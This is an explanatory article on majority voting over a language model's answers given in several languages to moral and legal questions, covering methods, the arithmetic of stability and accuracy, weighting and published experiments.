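# Majority voting over a language model's answers in several languages to moral and legal questions

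## Why the same moral or legal question is asked in several languages

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer questions. Most of these models work in dozens of languages, and their answers to moral and legal questions sometimes depend on the language the user writes in. One remedy, multilingual voting, is to ask the model the same question in several languages and return the most common answer.

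In an invented example, someone gives one model the same story in careful English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili versions. A dying man asks his daughter whether her brother has stopped drinking. Her brother still drinks, but she tells her father he has stopped. When asked whether what she did was acceptable or wrong, the model answers "acceptable" in English and Spanish and "wrong" in Chinese, Hindi and Swahili.

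The facts about the daughter were the same in all five versions, so the outcome depended on the user's language. An English speaker who asked for advice would be reassured, while a Hindi speaker would be reproached, and neither would learn of the other's answer. This is a problem for private advice, and a worse one for an organisation that acts on the answers, such as a legal-aid office that uses a model to sort tenants' claims into "landlord liable" and "landlord not liable". The office cannot look up the right answer as it could for a sum. Courts eventually settle some legal questions, but there is no authoritative answer in the daughter's case.

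One could defend a model that answers differently in different languages by arguing that their speakers hold different norms and that the model should follow them, but this works only if the answers match what those speakers think. It also does little to justify giving the tenant different answers, because the same law governs her lease whichever language she writes in.

A normative question is one about what is right, permitted or lawful, and a verdict is the model's final answer to it, reduced to a fixed label such as "acceptable" or "wrong". A multilingual vote involves translating the question, asking the model in each language, and counting the verdicts. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) also translate the instructions around the question, so that each prompt is entirely in one language. For the daughter, "wrong" wins by three to two, so every user now gets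 that verdict, including English speakers. A weighted vote counts some languages more than others, and enough extra weight on English and Spanish would reverse the result.

Collecting the verdicts is complicated because "yes" does not mean the same thing in every language. A Japanese speaker who answers "hai" (yes) to "Do you not agree?" confirms that she does not agree. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and classified each reply twice, once by its opening yes or no and once by the whole sentence. On average, the two classifications disagreed for 3.3% of replies to a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). A vote that counts only the opening yes or no would therefore record some disagreements that come from grammar rather than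 moral judgment.

### Where the idea came from

Majority voting over a model's answers began with arithmetic problems, before it was combined with translation. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used models that write out their working before they answer. Normally such a model picks the most likely next word at every step, which produces a single line of working. Wang and colleagues instead let the model choose words partly at random, so that the same question produced many different lines of working. They then ignored the working and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

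In one example, the model must find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's single best line of working left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled lines reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Given m sampled answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a for which aᵢ = a most often.

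Majority voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Weighting each sample by the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to it did no better, at 74.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that winning answers backed by a larger share of the samples were more often right, so a close vote is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong.

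Their explanation was that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. This is a good explanation for arithmetic, but it is much less obviously true of the daughter's lie, which may not have one correct answer. And with only two labels available, every mistaken line of reasoning ends at the same wrong verdict and adds a vote to it.

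In 2023 researchers began to vary the language of the reasoning as well. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Prompting*, took a vote over reasoning in several languages. They called this cross-lingual self-consistent prompting and tested it on mathematics. By 2026 researchers were also training models towards the majority answer, so that they would not need a vote for each question. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes training that moves a model's answers in each language towards its pooled answers in all of them. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about culture. Its training treats an answer in one language as the one to reject when it differs from the most common answer.

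### Accuracy and stability

A majority vote might improve accuracy, stability, or both. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference answer. Stability is the share of questions whose final verdict stays the same when the user asks in another language.

The reference answer to a moral question always reflects the judgment of particular people. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models against labels that originated in English, labels from Chinese annotators, and separate labels from native speakers of each of six languages. A model can be accurate by one of these standards and inaccurate by another. Measuring stability, meaning whether a model gives the same answer across languages, requires no reference answer, which is a large part of its appeal for moral questions.

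The daughter's case shows that the same gain in stability across languages can raise or lower agreement with a reference answer. Before the vote, five users asking in five languages got two "acceptable" and three "wrong" verdicts. After it, all five get "wrong". If the reference answer, from some panel of people, is "wrong", the vote has raised the number of users with a matching verdict from three to five. If the panel said "acceptable", the number has fallen from two to zero.

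A model's accuracy can also rise while its stability across languages falls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible verdicts, and gets the same 30 wrong in English and in Hindi. Its verdicts always match, so its stability is 100%, while its accuracy is 70%. If the model is then improved so that it gets 15 of those 30 questions right in English and the other 15 right in Hindi, its accuracy rises to 85% in both languages. But its verdicts now differ on all 30 questions, so its stability drops to 70%.

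Papers often report stability across languages as a plain percentage. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how models answered questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50.0%. These figures leave out refusals, and Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh. Counting a refusal as a different verdict would lower Mistral's figure.

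Percentages also flatter a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything. If it calls 95 stories in 100 "wrong" in every language, its verdicts will mostly coincide whatever it made of the stories. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for this, and researchers apply it here by treating each language as a rater. First take one question and find the share of pairs that agree. Five languages make ten pairs. In the daughter's case three pairs agree on "wrong" and one on "acceptable", so the share is 0.4. The average of this share over all the questions is the observed agreement, Po. The agreement to expect by chance, Pe, comes from squaring each label's overall share of the verdicts and adding the squares. Kappa, in the form that Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out, is

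κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for full agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If 80% of pairs agree and "wrong" makes up 60% of all verdicts, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.52 and kappa is 0.58. If "wrong" makes up 85% of verdicts instead, Pe rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22, although the languages agree just as often.

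Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to judge whether answers to questions were correct, and supplied only correct answers. On a reading test in 11 languages, GPT-3.5 was right 97.67% of the time with a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o was right 92.04% of the time with a kappa of 0.37. Despite its lower kappa, GPT-3.5 gave verdicts that agreed in about 96% of language pairs, against about 91% for GPT-4o, if we work backwards from the kappa formula. Its kappa is low because it said "correct" so often that chance alone accounts for nearly all of its agreement. Kappa and the raw agreement rate are both valid but measure different things, and a low kappa by itself does not mean that users in different languages often get different verdicts.

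A high kappa does not mean that the verdicts are right. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) reports accuracy alongside kappa because a model can be consistent and "systematically wrong".

### What to compare a vote with

Comparing a five-language vote with one answer in one language, which is what a user gets today, shows whether the whole procedure is worthwhile. But any improvement could come from using five answers instead of one, rather than from using several languages. Self-consistency had already raised accuracy substantially by collecting more answers without translation.

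So a fair test needs a second comparison, the same-budget baseline, which is a vote over the same number of answers, all in one language. There are two usual ways to get those answers, and *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both. One is to give the model the same English question repeatedly with different random seeds, and the other is to have a model reword the English question several times. If the multilingual vote beats both baselines, changing the language added something that new seeds and rewording did not. The baseline's language also matters, because a multilingual vote that includes English may easily beat a vote over five answers in a language the model handles badly and still lose to one over five answers in English.

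The same-budget baseline has a built-in disadvantage on stability if each user's answers all come from that user's own language. The model might consistently answer "wrong" five times in Hindi and "acceptable" five times in English. Repetition removes the randomness within each language but not the difference between them. Translating every question into English before voting would remove most of that difference, but every user would then get the model's English verdict.

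### Languages with much and little text

Models handle some languages worse than others largely because less of their training data is in those languages. Languages with a lot of training text are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. Website counts give a rough idea of the imbalance, though sites vary in length and developers choose what to train on. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish at 6.0%. The cutoff for low-resource is a matter of judgment. Fu and Liu count Arabic as low-resource, and *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) counts Vietnamese.

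The language of a question can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues gave Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, mathematics problems and took the most common of ten answers in each language. The model scored 88.0% in English and 73.6% in Telugu, a gap they attributed to scarce training text.

In the daughter's case, Hindi and Swahili supply two of the three votes for "wrong". If the model understands the story less well in those languages, the majority may reflect misunderstanding more than any moral view. Weighting English more heavily would guard against that, but it would also give the most influence to the language that already dominates the training data, and whoever chose the weights would have to justify them.

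### Evidence about the vote and evidence about the disagreement

Researchers have tested the vote itself on other subjects. Yu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used mathematics questions, Gao and colleagues used mathematics and science questions, and Fu and Lu had models judge whether proposed answers to reading, commonsense and knowledge questions were correct. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses factual questions. In its method, the model is shown its answers in several languages and prompted to choose the majority answer. All of these tasks have an accepted answer to score against.

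Research on moral questions measures how far a model's verdicts differ between languages. Farid and colleagues did this for 13 models in six languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the language of the dilemma from the language the model reasons in, using English and Chinese, and found that the reasoning language mattered about twice as much. For a vote, translating the question may therefore change little if the model still reasons in English. Neither group took a vote and scored the result, and no published experiment appears to have done so on a moral or legal benchmark. The case for using a multilingual vote on normative questions therefore rests on inference from subjects where the answers are known.

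## How the vote is carried out, and what its arithmetic implies

Each step of a multilingual vote, from picking the languages to counting the verdicts, involves a choice that can change the result. Two teams can therefore get different results from the same model even if both take a majority over five languages.

### Choosing the languages

With two possible verdicts, an odd number of languages prevents ties, as long as the model gives a usable verdict in each one. The choice of languages can also change the result. In the daughter's case, there are ten ways to pick three of the five languages. Seven of them give a majority for "wrong" and three for "acceptable".

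Yu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by having Gemma2-9B answer 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages and scoring the vote for every possible combination of languages. The best pair, English and Russian, reached 90.8%. The best set of six reached 92.1%, but adding the other five languages lowered the score to 91.3%. The best set of three was Spanish, Russian and Swahili, although Swahili on its own scored well below English and slightly below French and German. A language helps a vote if it is right where the others are wrong, which its own accuracy doesn't measure. The gaps are small, though. The best six beat the best pair by 1.3 points, or about three questions, and Yu and colleagues picked the best sets on the same questions they scored them on, which inflates those sets' scores.

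Gao and colleagues found a larger effect on science questions. With majority voting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.4% over one favourable set of four languages, chosen with hindsight, and an average of 49.0% over random sets of four.

### Translating the question and the instructions

Either a separate system or the model itself can translate. Yu and colleagues used Google Translate for one of their two question sets, while Fu and Lu had the model translate. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* also uses the model's own translations. These translations are noisy, but an outside translator might add knowledge that the model lacks, and the experiment would then no longer measure the model alone. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a good verdict, and a better translator should help them, because a model that is weak in Swahili will both write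 poor Swahili and misread it.

How good the translation has to be probably depends on the question. Gao and colleagues compared professional and machine translations of the same science questions. With random sets of four languages, the two kinds of translation gave votes within half a point of each other for all three models. Translation quality is likely to matter more for moral stories. If the original says that the daughter told her father her brother had stopped drinking, a translator who writes that she "lied to her father" has partly answered the question. In the tenant's claim, the translated word for "lease" or "liable" may bring in rules from another country's law, or a model asked in Spanish may apply Spanish or Mexican law. Stating the governing law in every version would guard against the second problem.

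Yu and colleagues also translated the instructions around the question, whereas *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* keeps them in the user's language. If a Japanese user's question is to go through English, the model gets a Japanese instruction to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. This avoids mixing languages within the prompt, but it means that every prompt depends on the user's language, which matters for stability.

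### Fixing the language the model reasons in

A model that receives a question in Hindi may still reason about it in English. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning language affects moral verdicts more than the question's language does, so whoever runs the vote has to control both.

Qin and colleagues controlled only the language of the reasoning. They left the question in its original language and told the model to understand the task step by step in a chosen target language. In a second turn they told it to solve the task, then asked for the answer in a fixed format. They repeated this for several target languages and used the answers as votes. Yu and colleagues wrote their prompts entirely in the target language, so the model usually reasons in that language too.

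Letting the model choose the language of each answer doesn't work well for a five-language vote, because most of the answers would be in English. Gao and colleagues tried prompts that gave the model this choice. Whenever the prompt allowed English, Qwen2.5-72B chose it for at least 99.7% of the questions. When the prompt listed permitted languages without English and didn't ask the model to translate the question first, it still answered 62.1% of the questions in English.

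### One answer per language, or several

The simplest vote uses one answer in each language. Yu and colleagues instead pooled 110 answers, ten in each of 11 languages. Collecting more answers per language reduces the effect of chance on each language's verdict.

When a model answers several times in each language, the result can depend on how the answers are counted. Suppose a model answers five times in each of three languages. In English it answers "acceptable" all five times, and in Hindi and Swahili it answers "acceptable" twice and "wrong" three times. Pooling all 15 answers gives "acceptable" by nine to six. Taking the majority within each language and then counting languages gives "wrong" by two to one. Pooling gives more influence to languages in which the model answers consistently. That makes sense if consistent answers are more likely to be right, as they were for the arithmetic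 problems in Wang and colleagues' work, but a model can also be consistently mistaken. Collecting more answers in some languages than in others also weights a pooled vote toward those languages.

### Turning answers into labels

Counting votes across languages requires treating "incorrecto" in Spanish and "galat" in Hindi as the same verdict. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* converts every final answer to a standard form, such as a number. For a moral or legal question, the equivalent is a short list of labels with an agreed translation in each language. Asking for one of those labels is safer than asking a yes-or-no question, given the trouble Huang and colleagues had with "yes".

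The method used to extract final answers from a model's text can change scores a great deal. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma2-9B on the same mathematics questions with two different extraction programs. With the first, a vote over ten answers scored 71.6% in English and 75.2% in Chinese. With the second, it scored 88.0% in English and 80.0% in Chinese. Weighting languages by their measured accuracy would therefore have favoured Chinese with the first program and English with the second.

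### Counting

If v₁ to vₖ are the verdicts from k languages, the plain vote returns the label v with the largest count:

N(v) = Σᵢ 1[vᵢ = v]

Here 1[vᵢ = v] is 1 if language i returned the label v and 0 otherwise. This is the self-consistency rule with languages in place of repeated samples, and Qin and colleagues' voting formula is essentially the same. For the daughter, N("wrong") is 3 and N("acceptable") is 2.

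A model can also be prompted to do the counting, as in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. This is useful when the answers are names or phrases, because the model can recognise one name written in several scripts. A second prompt in the same paper includes a warning that the most common answer may be wrong and that knowledge about the question may be more accurate in some languages. The two prompts performed about equally well. On general facts, the counting prompt improved on a direct answer in the user's language by 17.6 points and the second prompt by 17.4. On facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages, the gains were 15.3 and 16.0 points.

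A model asked to count the votes may judge the answers instead. Gao and colleagues had models compare their own answers in pairs and pick the better one. Llama 3.1 70B picked its English answer 54.3% of the time when that answer was right and 45.4% of the time when it was wrong. It picked its Hungarian answer 10.8% of the time when that answer was right and 13.6% of the time when it was wrong. Those models were judging answers rather than counting them, so a counting prompt may be less biased. But when the verdicts are fixed labels, a few lines of code can count them without error, so there is little reason to ask a model.

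After the count, the user still needs a reply in her language. An English speaker who asks about the daughter gets the verdict "wrong", but the model's English reasoning led to "acceptable". To give her reasons that fit the verdict, the system has to translate the reasoning from Chinese, Hindi or Swahili.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

An odd number of languages prevents ties only if the model gives a verdict in every language. If the model refuses to judge the daughter in Swahili, the vote is two to two.

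Researchers have settled ties in different ways. *SLMJury* (2026), which uses panels of three models to judge answers, returns the label that at least two models chose, or "Undefined" if no label has two votes. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) counts an even split as an incorrect answer. That is reasonable for scoring an experiment, but a legal-aid office can't use it to decide what to do with a claim. A working system could report the split and give no verdict, or it could let one language break ties. If that is the user's own language, the verdict on every tied question again depends on which language the user speaks.

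The way refusals are counted can change the result even without a tie. Suppose the model refuses in Hindi and Swahili. Counting only the remaining verdicts gives "acceptable" by two to one, while a rule that requires three votes out of five gives no verdict. Refusals can also cluster in one language, as Mistral's did in Romansh, and a system that drops them in effect removes that language from the vote.

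Besides refusals, some answers are unreadable. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* uses multiple-choice questions and a program that searches each response for an answer, trying formats in a fixed order. For some models, the program then retries unreadable cases with up to three new prompts and leaves the entry blank if all three fail. The first retry asks the model to think step by step, but the second asks for just the letter, so a retried vote may involve no written reasoning. If a model breaks the format more often in Swahili than in English, more of its Swahili votes will come from retries.

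### Weighting the languages

The plain vote gives every language the same influence, even if the model is much better in some than in others. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush on how to weight experts of known accuracy. If language i is right with probability pᵢ, its vote should count for

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

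and the verdict with the larger total weight wins. In practice pᵢ would be the share of test questions on which the model's verdict in that language matched the reference answer. Suppose that in the daughter's case the five accuracies are as follows.

| Language | Verdict | Accuracy p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | acceptable | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Spanish | acceptable | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Chinese | wrong | 0.75 | 1.10 |
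| Hindi | wrong | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Swahili | wrong | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The weighted vote reverses the plain one and returns "acceptable" by 3.93 to 2.12. English alone slightly outweighs Chinese, Hindi and Swahili together.

The formula comes from treating each language's answer as evidence. If English is right 90% of the time, the model is nine times as likely to say "acceptable" in English when the reference answer is "acceptable" as when it is "wrong". For Spanish the factor is 5.67. Factors from independent evidence multiply, so the two answers together favour "acceptable" by a factor of 51. The other three languages favour "wrong" by 3 × 1.86 × 1.5, or about 8.4. Dividing 51 by 8.4 gives odds of about 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that the reference answer is "acceptable". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why the rule looks like a vote.

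If the five languages make mistakes independently, the plain vote would be right 90.6% of the time and the weighted vote 93.4%. English alone would be right 90% of the time, so adding the other four languages without weights improves accuracy here by only 0.6 percentage points.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for answers from language models and extends them to more than two labels. With K labels, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). If the legal-aid office adds "partly liable" as a third label, a language whose answers are right only 45% of the time still gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right a third of the time. With two labels, the same language gets a negative weight, so its "wrong" counts as a vote for "acceptable".

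### What the weights assume

The weights are the best possible only under three assumptions, and each is doubtful for moral questions.

One assumption is that both verdicts are equally common among the reference answers. If 90% of the stories in a collection have the reference answer "wrong", that share is itself evidence for "wrong", with a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Adding it to the 2.12 for "wrong" gives 4.32, which exceeds the 3.93 for "acceptable". In this example, the result changes to "wrong" once "wrong" makes up more than about 86% of the reference answers. Berend and Kontorovich point out that this assumption is easy to fix, because one can estimate the share from data.

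The formula also assumes that a language is equally accurate whichever verdict is right. Suppose that in Swahili the model correctly classifies 95% of the "wrong" stories but only 25% of the "acceptable" ones, because it answers "wrong" to most stories. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 60%, so the formula gives its vote a weight of 0.41 whichever verdict it returns. But a Swahili "wrong" should have a weight of only 0.24, and the rarer "acceptable" should have a weight of 1.61. Using separate weights for the two verdicts would fix this, but estimating them would take more test questions.

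Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, and Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive one. It requires that, once we know the reference answer, we can't use a mistake in one language to predict whether the model makes the same mistake in another. But all the votes come from one model with one set of training data. If its Spanish verdict nearly always follows its English one, the Spanish vote adds almost no information, and the weighted vote counts the same evidence twice. Without the Spanish vote, the lead for "acceptable" shrinks from 1.81 to 0.07.

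The weights are also sensitive to errors in measuring accuracy. A language that gets 45 of 50 test questions right has a weight of 2.20. With 42 right the weight would be 1.66, and with 48 right it would be 3.18, although luck could easily account for three questions either way. With all 50 right the weight is infinite, and no combination of other languages could outvote it. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. In the daughter's case, "acceptable" still wins with this weight, but by a narrower margin, 0.75 to 0.50. However, the cautious weight makes too little use of a language that is far more accurate than the rest.

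Measuring accuracy on a moral question also means choosing whose judgments to measure it against. Suppose the accuracies above were measured against a panel of English speakers, and that using a panel of Swahili speakers reverses the order, with 0.90 for Swahili and 0.60 for English. The weighted vote then returns "wrong" by 5.03 to 1.02, even though the formula and the model's five verdicts are the same. A plain vote avoids this choice but still depends on which languages it includes.

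### When a vote beats its best language

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves it for an odd number of independent voters who are each right with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then right more often than any one voter, its accuracy rises towards 100% as voters join, and no other way of combining the votes does better. For example, if a model's answers in five languages are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, at least three will be right 83.7% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each answer is right less than half the time. If each of the five has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

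When a model is more accurate in some languages than others, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best language alone. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.90 in English and 0.60 in each of two other languages, all independent. The majority is right if English and at least one other language are right, which has probability 0.90 × 0.84, or 0.756. It is also right if English is wrong and both others are right, which has probability 0.10 × 0.36, or 0.036. The total is 0.792, almost 11 percentage points below English alone. The weighted vote avoids this loss only because it always gives the English answer. English has a weight of 2.20 and the other two languages have a combined weight of 0.81, so their answers can't change the result.

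Even when a model is equally accurate in every language, the result of the vote depends on how its mistakes overlap. Suppose the model answers 100 questions in English, Spanish and Hindi and gets 80 right in each language, making 60 mistakes in all. The majority is wrong on every question that the model gets wrong in at least two languages.

| How the mistakes fall | Questions on which the languages disagree | Accuracy of the vote |
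|---|---|---|
| In pairs: exactly two languages wrong on each of 30 questions | 30 | 70% |
| All three languages wrong on the same 20 questions | 0 | 80% |
| Independently | 48 | 89.6% |
| Never together: one language wrong on each of 60 questions | 60 | 100% |

So three languages at 0.80 can produce a vote anywhere from 10 points worse to 20 points better than one of them alone. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024), which applies the jury theorem to language models, states that without independence the majority should not do better than the best single voter. That is too strong as a general rule, since the vote in the last row of the table is perfect even though the mistakes are not independent. But it is a fair warning in practice, because one model's mistakes in different languages are more likely to fall on the same questions than on different ones.

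This limits what we can learn from existing studies. We can't work out a vote's score from a model's accuracy in each language, or from how often the languages disagree. In the table above, the vote scores worse with 30 disagreements than with none. We need the verdict on each question in each language. Researchers who have kept those verdicts could score a vote without running the model again, as *SLMJury* computed its three-judge panels from stored judgments.

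### Why the vote makes verdicts stable

If the system always asks the same five versions of the question in the same five languages, the five verdicts are the same for every user, and so is the majority. The result is therefore stable across users' languages, however much the verdicts disagree and whether or not any of them is right. Fu and Lu report Fleiss' kappa for the other methods they tested but leave it blank for the multilingual vote, presumably because there is only one pooled verdict and so nothing to compare across languages.

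The set of languages has to be the same for everyone. If a system always asks in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and adds the user's own language as the fifth, the user's language decides the daughter's case, just as it did without a vote, because the first four split two to two. The same could happen if the model picks the languages for each question, because its choice may depend on the language the question is asked in.

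Translation is a further source of instability in real use. If an English speaker asks a question, the English prompt is in her own words, but if a Hindi speaker asks it, the English prompt is a translation. The two prompts will differ in wording, and sometimes the verdicts will too. A test set with one fixed translation per language can't detect this, so a vote could score 100% for stability and still give different verdicts to people who describe the same situation in their own words.

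A real system can fall short of full agreement between languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* reports that when models answered factual questions directly, 49.8% of the pairs of answers to the same question in two languages agreed. When the models went through a fixed set of languages and then combined the answers, 74.1% agreed. Better accuracy alone would have raised agreement to 68.1%, since two correct answers always agree. The remaining disagreement, about a quarter of the pairs, could come from the instructions staying in the user's language, the model doing both the translating and the combining, or the randomness in its answers.

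Randomness in the model's answers changes the result most often when the vote is close. Suppose the model usually answers "wrong" about the daughter in three languages and "acceptable" in two, and gives its usual verdict in each language nine times out of ten. A new vote then returns "wrong" about 78% of the time and "acceptable" about 22% of the time, so two users who each trigger a new vote get the same verdict only 65% of the time. Without a vote, two users writing in different languages would get the same verdict about 44% of the time. If the model usually answered "wrong" in all five languages, two users who each triggered a new vote would get the same verdict 98% of the time. Storing the first verdict and reusing it would prevent these disagreements for repeated questions, and having the model always pick its most likely next word would prevent most of them for new ones.

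A theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition under which a majority vote among an odd number of models cannot change. More than half of the models must give the same verdict and keep it under every allowed change of input; the other models' answers then make no difference. The same reasoning applies to one model asked in several languages. In the daughter's case, the theorem would apply only if the verdict stayed "wrong" in Chinese, Hindi and Swahili through every retranslation. A wider margin makes the condition easier to meet. If the vote were unanimous, a stable verdict in any three of the five languages would be enough.

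Stability is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence that a method is good. A program that answers "wrong" to every question is perfectly stable. Translating every question into English and asking once would be about as stable as the vote, with one answer instead of five. Greater stability did not always bring greater accuracy in Fu and Lu's method, in which the model reviews its conflicting verdicts and judges again. Agreement between languages rose with every round up to the fifth, but accuracy peaked at the third.

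## Experiments in which a multilingual vote raised accuracy

A vote over a fixed set of languages is almost guaranteed to be stable, but it is accurate only if the majority tends to be right. Researchers have tested accuracy on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics. The usual test set is MGSM, which has 250 grade-school word problems manually translated from English into ten other languages. Each question is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two methods amounts to two or three questions.

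### An early test on GPT-3.5

In 2023 Qin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer MGSM questions by reasoning in several languages, then took a vote over the answers. Averaged over the ten question languages other than English, the vote was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for a single answer reasoned in English with the same two-step prompt. Translating the question into English first gave 68.4%, and reasoning in the question's own language gave 51.0%.

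These comparisons tested a vote over several answers against a single answer. The vote's lead over ordinary self-consistency, which also collects several answers, was smaller, about 4.5 points on average. For Telugu speakers, the vote scored 52.0%, lower than the 58.0% from plain translation into English.

With this version of the vote, accuracy also varied widely between users' languages, because each question stayed in the user's language. Accuracy was 87.6% for questions in Russian and 52.0% for the same questions in Telugu. So on at least 35.6% of the questions, a Russian speaker would have got the right answer and a Telugu speaker a wrong one.

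Qin and colleagues also added languages one at a time, ordered by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Accuracy rose as they added languages with more than 4% of the archive and fell as they added those with smaller shares.

Their other test, XCOPA, is closer in format to a moral verdict. It contains commonsense questions in 11 languages, each describing a situation and offering two possible causes or effects. The vote raised average accuracy from 85.3% to 92.7%, and accuracy in Quechua from 63.6% to 85.8%. However, on this test Qin and colleagues compared the vote only with single answers, so some of the gain may come from asking the model several times.

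Several later methods replaced the plain count of votes. *Less Languages, Less Tokens* (2026) lists some, such as AutoCAP, which automatically selects the languages and weights each one, and Best-of-L, which uses a separate scoring model to rank the answers. *AdaMCoT* (2025) reports that, in a re-run of AutoCAP with six languages, the model consistently gave more weight to the language of the prompt. In a vote on a moral question, such weights would make the result depend on the user's language again, which the vote is supposed to prevent.

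### Two languages on Chinese mathematics

Yu and colleagues tested three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on CMATH, a set of Chinese mathematics problems. Each model answered every question ten times in Chinese and ten times in English. The researchers compared single-language votes with two-language votes over the same number of answers. The two-language votes alternated between the languages, so a vote over ten answers used five in each.

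| Model | Ten answers in Chinese | Ten answers in English | Five in each | Gain over stronger language | Gain over weaker language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 85.8% | 77.3% | 86.8% | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.8% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.7% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The gains of 9.5, 6.5 and 6.0 points in the paper's abstract are measured against the weaker language. Someone who already knew that DeepSeek-Math was better in Chinese would gain only 1.0 point by replacing half the Chinese answers with English ones.

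The larger figures still matter to a user who doesn't know which language to pick. On the same questions, DeepSeek-Math was better in Chinese and Qwen2.5-Math was better in English, so a user could easily guess wrong. For each model, the vote was slightly more accurate than the better language, and nobody had to know which language that was. This makes voting attractive for moral questions, where there may be no agreed way to find out which language a model is "better" in.

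The DeepSeek-Math result also shows that a vote on arithmetic can be much more accurate than the single answers it combines. A single English answer was right 50.0% to 54.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% to 78.5% for a single Chinese answer. A vote over ten English answers was right 77.3% of the time, which suggests that the wrong answers were spread over many different numbers, so the right one often won without a majority.

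This isn't possible when a question has only two labels. Answers that are right 52% of the time are then barely better than coin flips, and the weighting formula for independent voters would give them a weight of 0.08, compared with 1.21 for answers that are right 77% of the time.

Adding more answers to the vote made little difference after the first few. DeepSeek-Math's two-language vote reached 87.0% accuracy with seven answers and stayed between 86.7% and 87.5% as the number of answers rose to twenty.

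Yu and colleagues also tried the two-language vote on MGSM with Gemma2-9B, whose single answers were about equally accurate in Chinese (69.4%) and English (69.5%). The vote over ten answers scored 77.6%, 2.4 points above ten Chinese answers and 6.0 above ten English ones. They concluded that the vote helps even when the model is equally accurate in both languages. But these scores come from the first of their two answer-extraction programs, which must have missed many correct English answers, since the second gave a much higher English score. Some of the vote's gain may have come from Chinese answers making up for the English ones the program missed.

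### Eleven languages

With the second extraction program, a majority vote over one answer in each of 11 languages scored 90.8% on MGSM, against 88.0% for a vote over ten answers in English, a difference of seven questions out of 250. The comparison is fair because the two votes used nearly the same number of answers and English was the model's best language. The multilingual vote benefited from the model being almost as accurate in Spanish (87.6%) and Russian (86.8%) as in English.

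Yu and colleagues added answers to the vote until it had ten in each language. Accuracy peaked at 92.0% after 24 answers, then stayed between 90.4% and 91.6%, ending at 91.6% after 110. At its peak, the vote got one more question right than it did at the end. They found the peak by checking accuracy after every added answer, so it isn't evidence that 24 is a good number to collect.

Yu and colleagues searched over sets of languages, scoring each set by its average accuracy once the vote had more than 20 answers. The best set of six languages narrowly beat all eleven. The researchers said accuracy declined after six because extra languages bring in conflicting answers, which can outvote correct ones.

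A vote over six languages can be more accurate than a vote over all eleven, but the difference here is only 0.83 points, or about two questions, and picking the best sets with hindsight could account for it. There are 462 ways to choose six languages out of eleven, so even if every set were equally good in the long run, the highest-scoring of them would probably beat the single set of eleven by chance.

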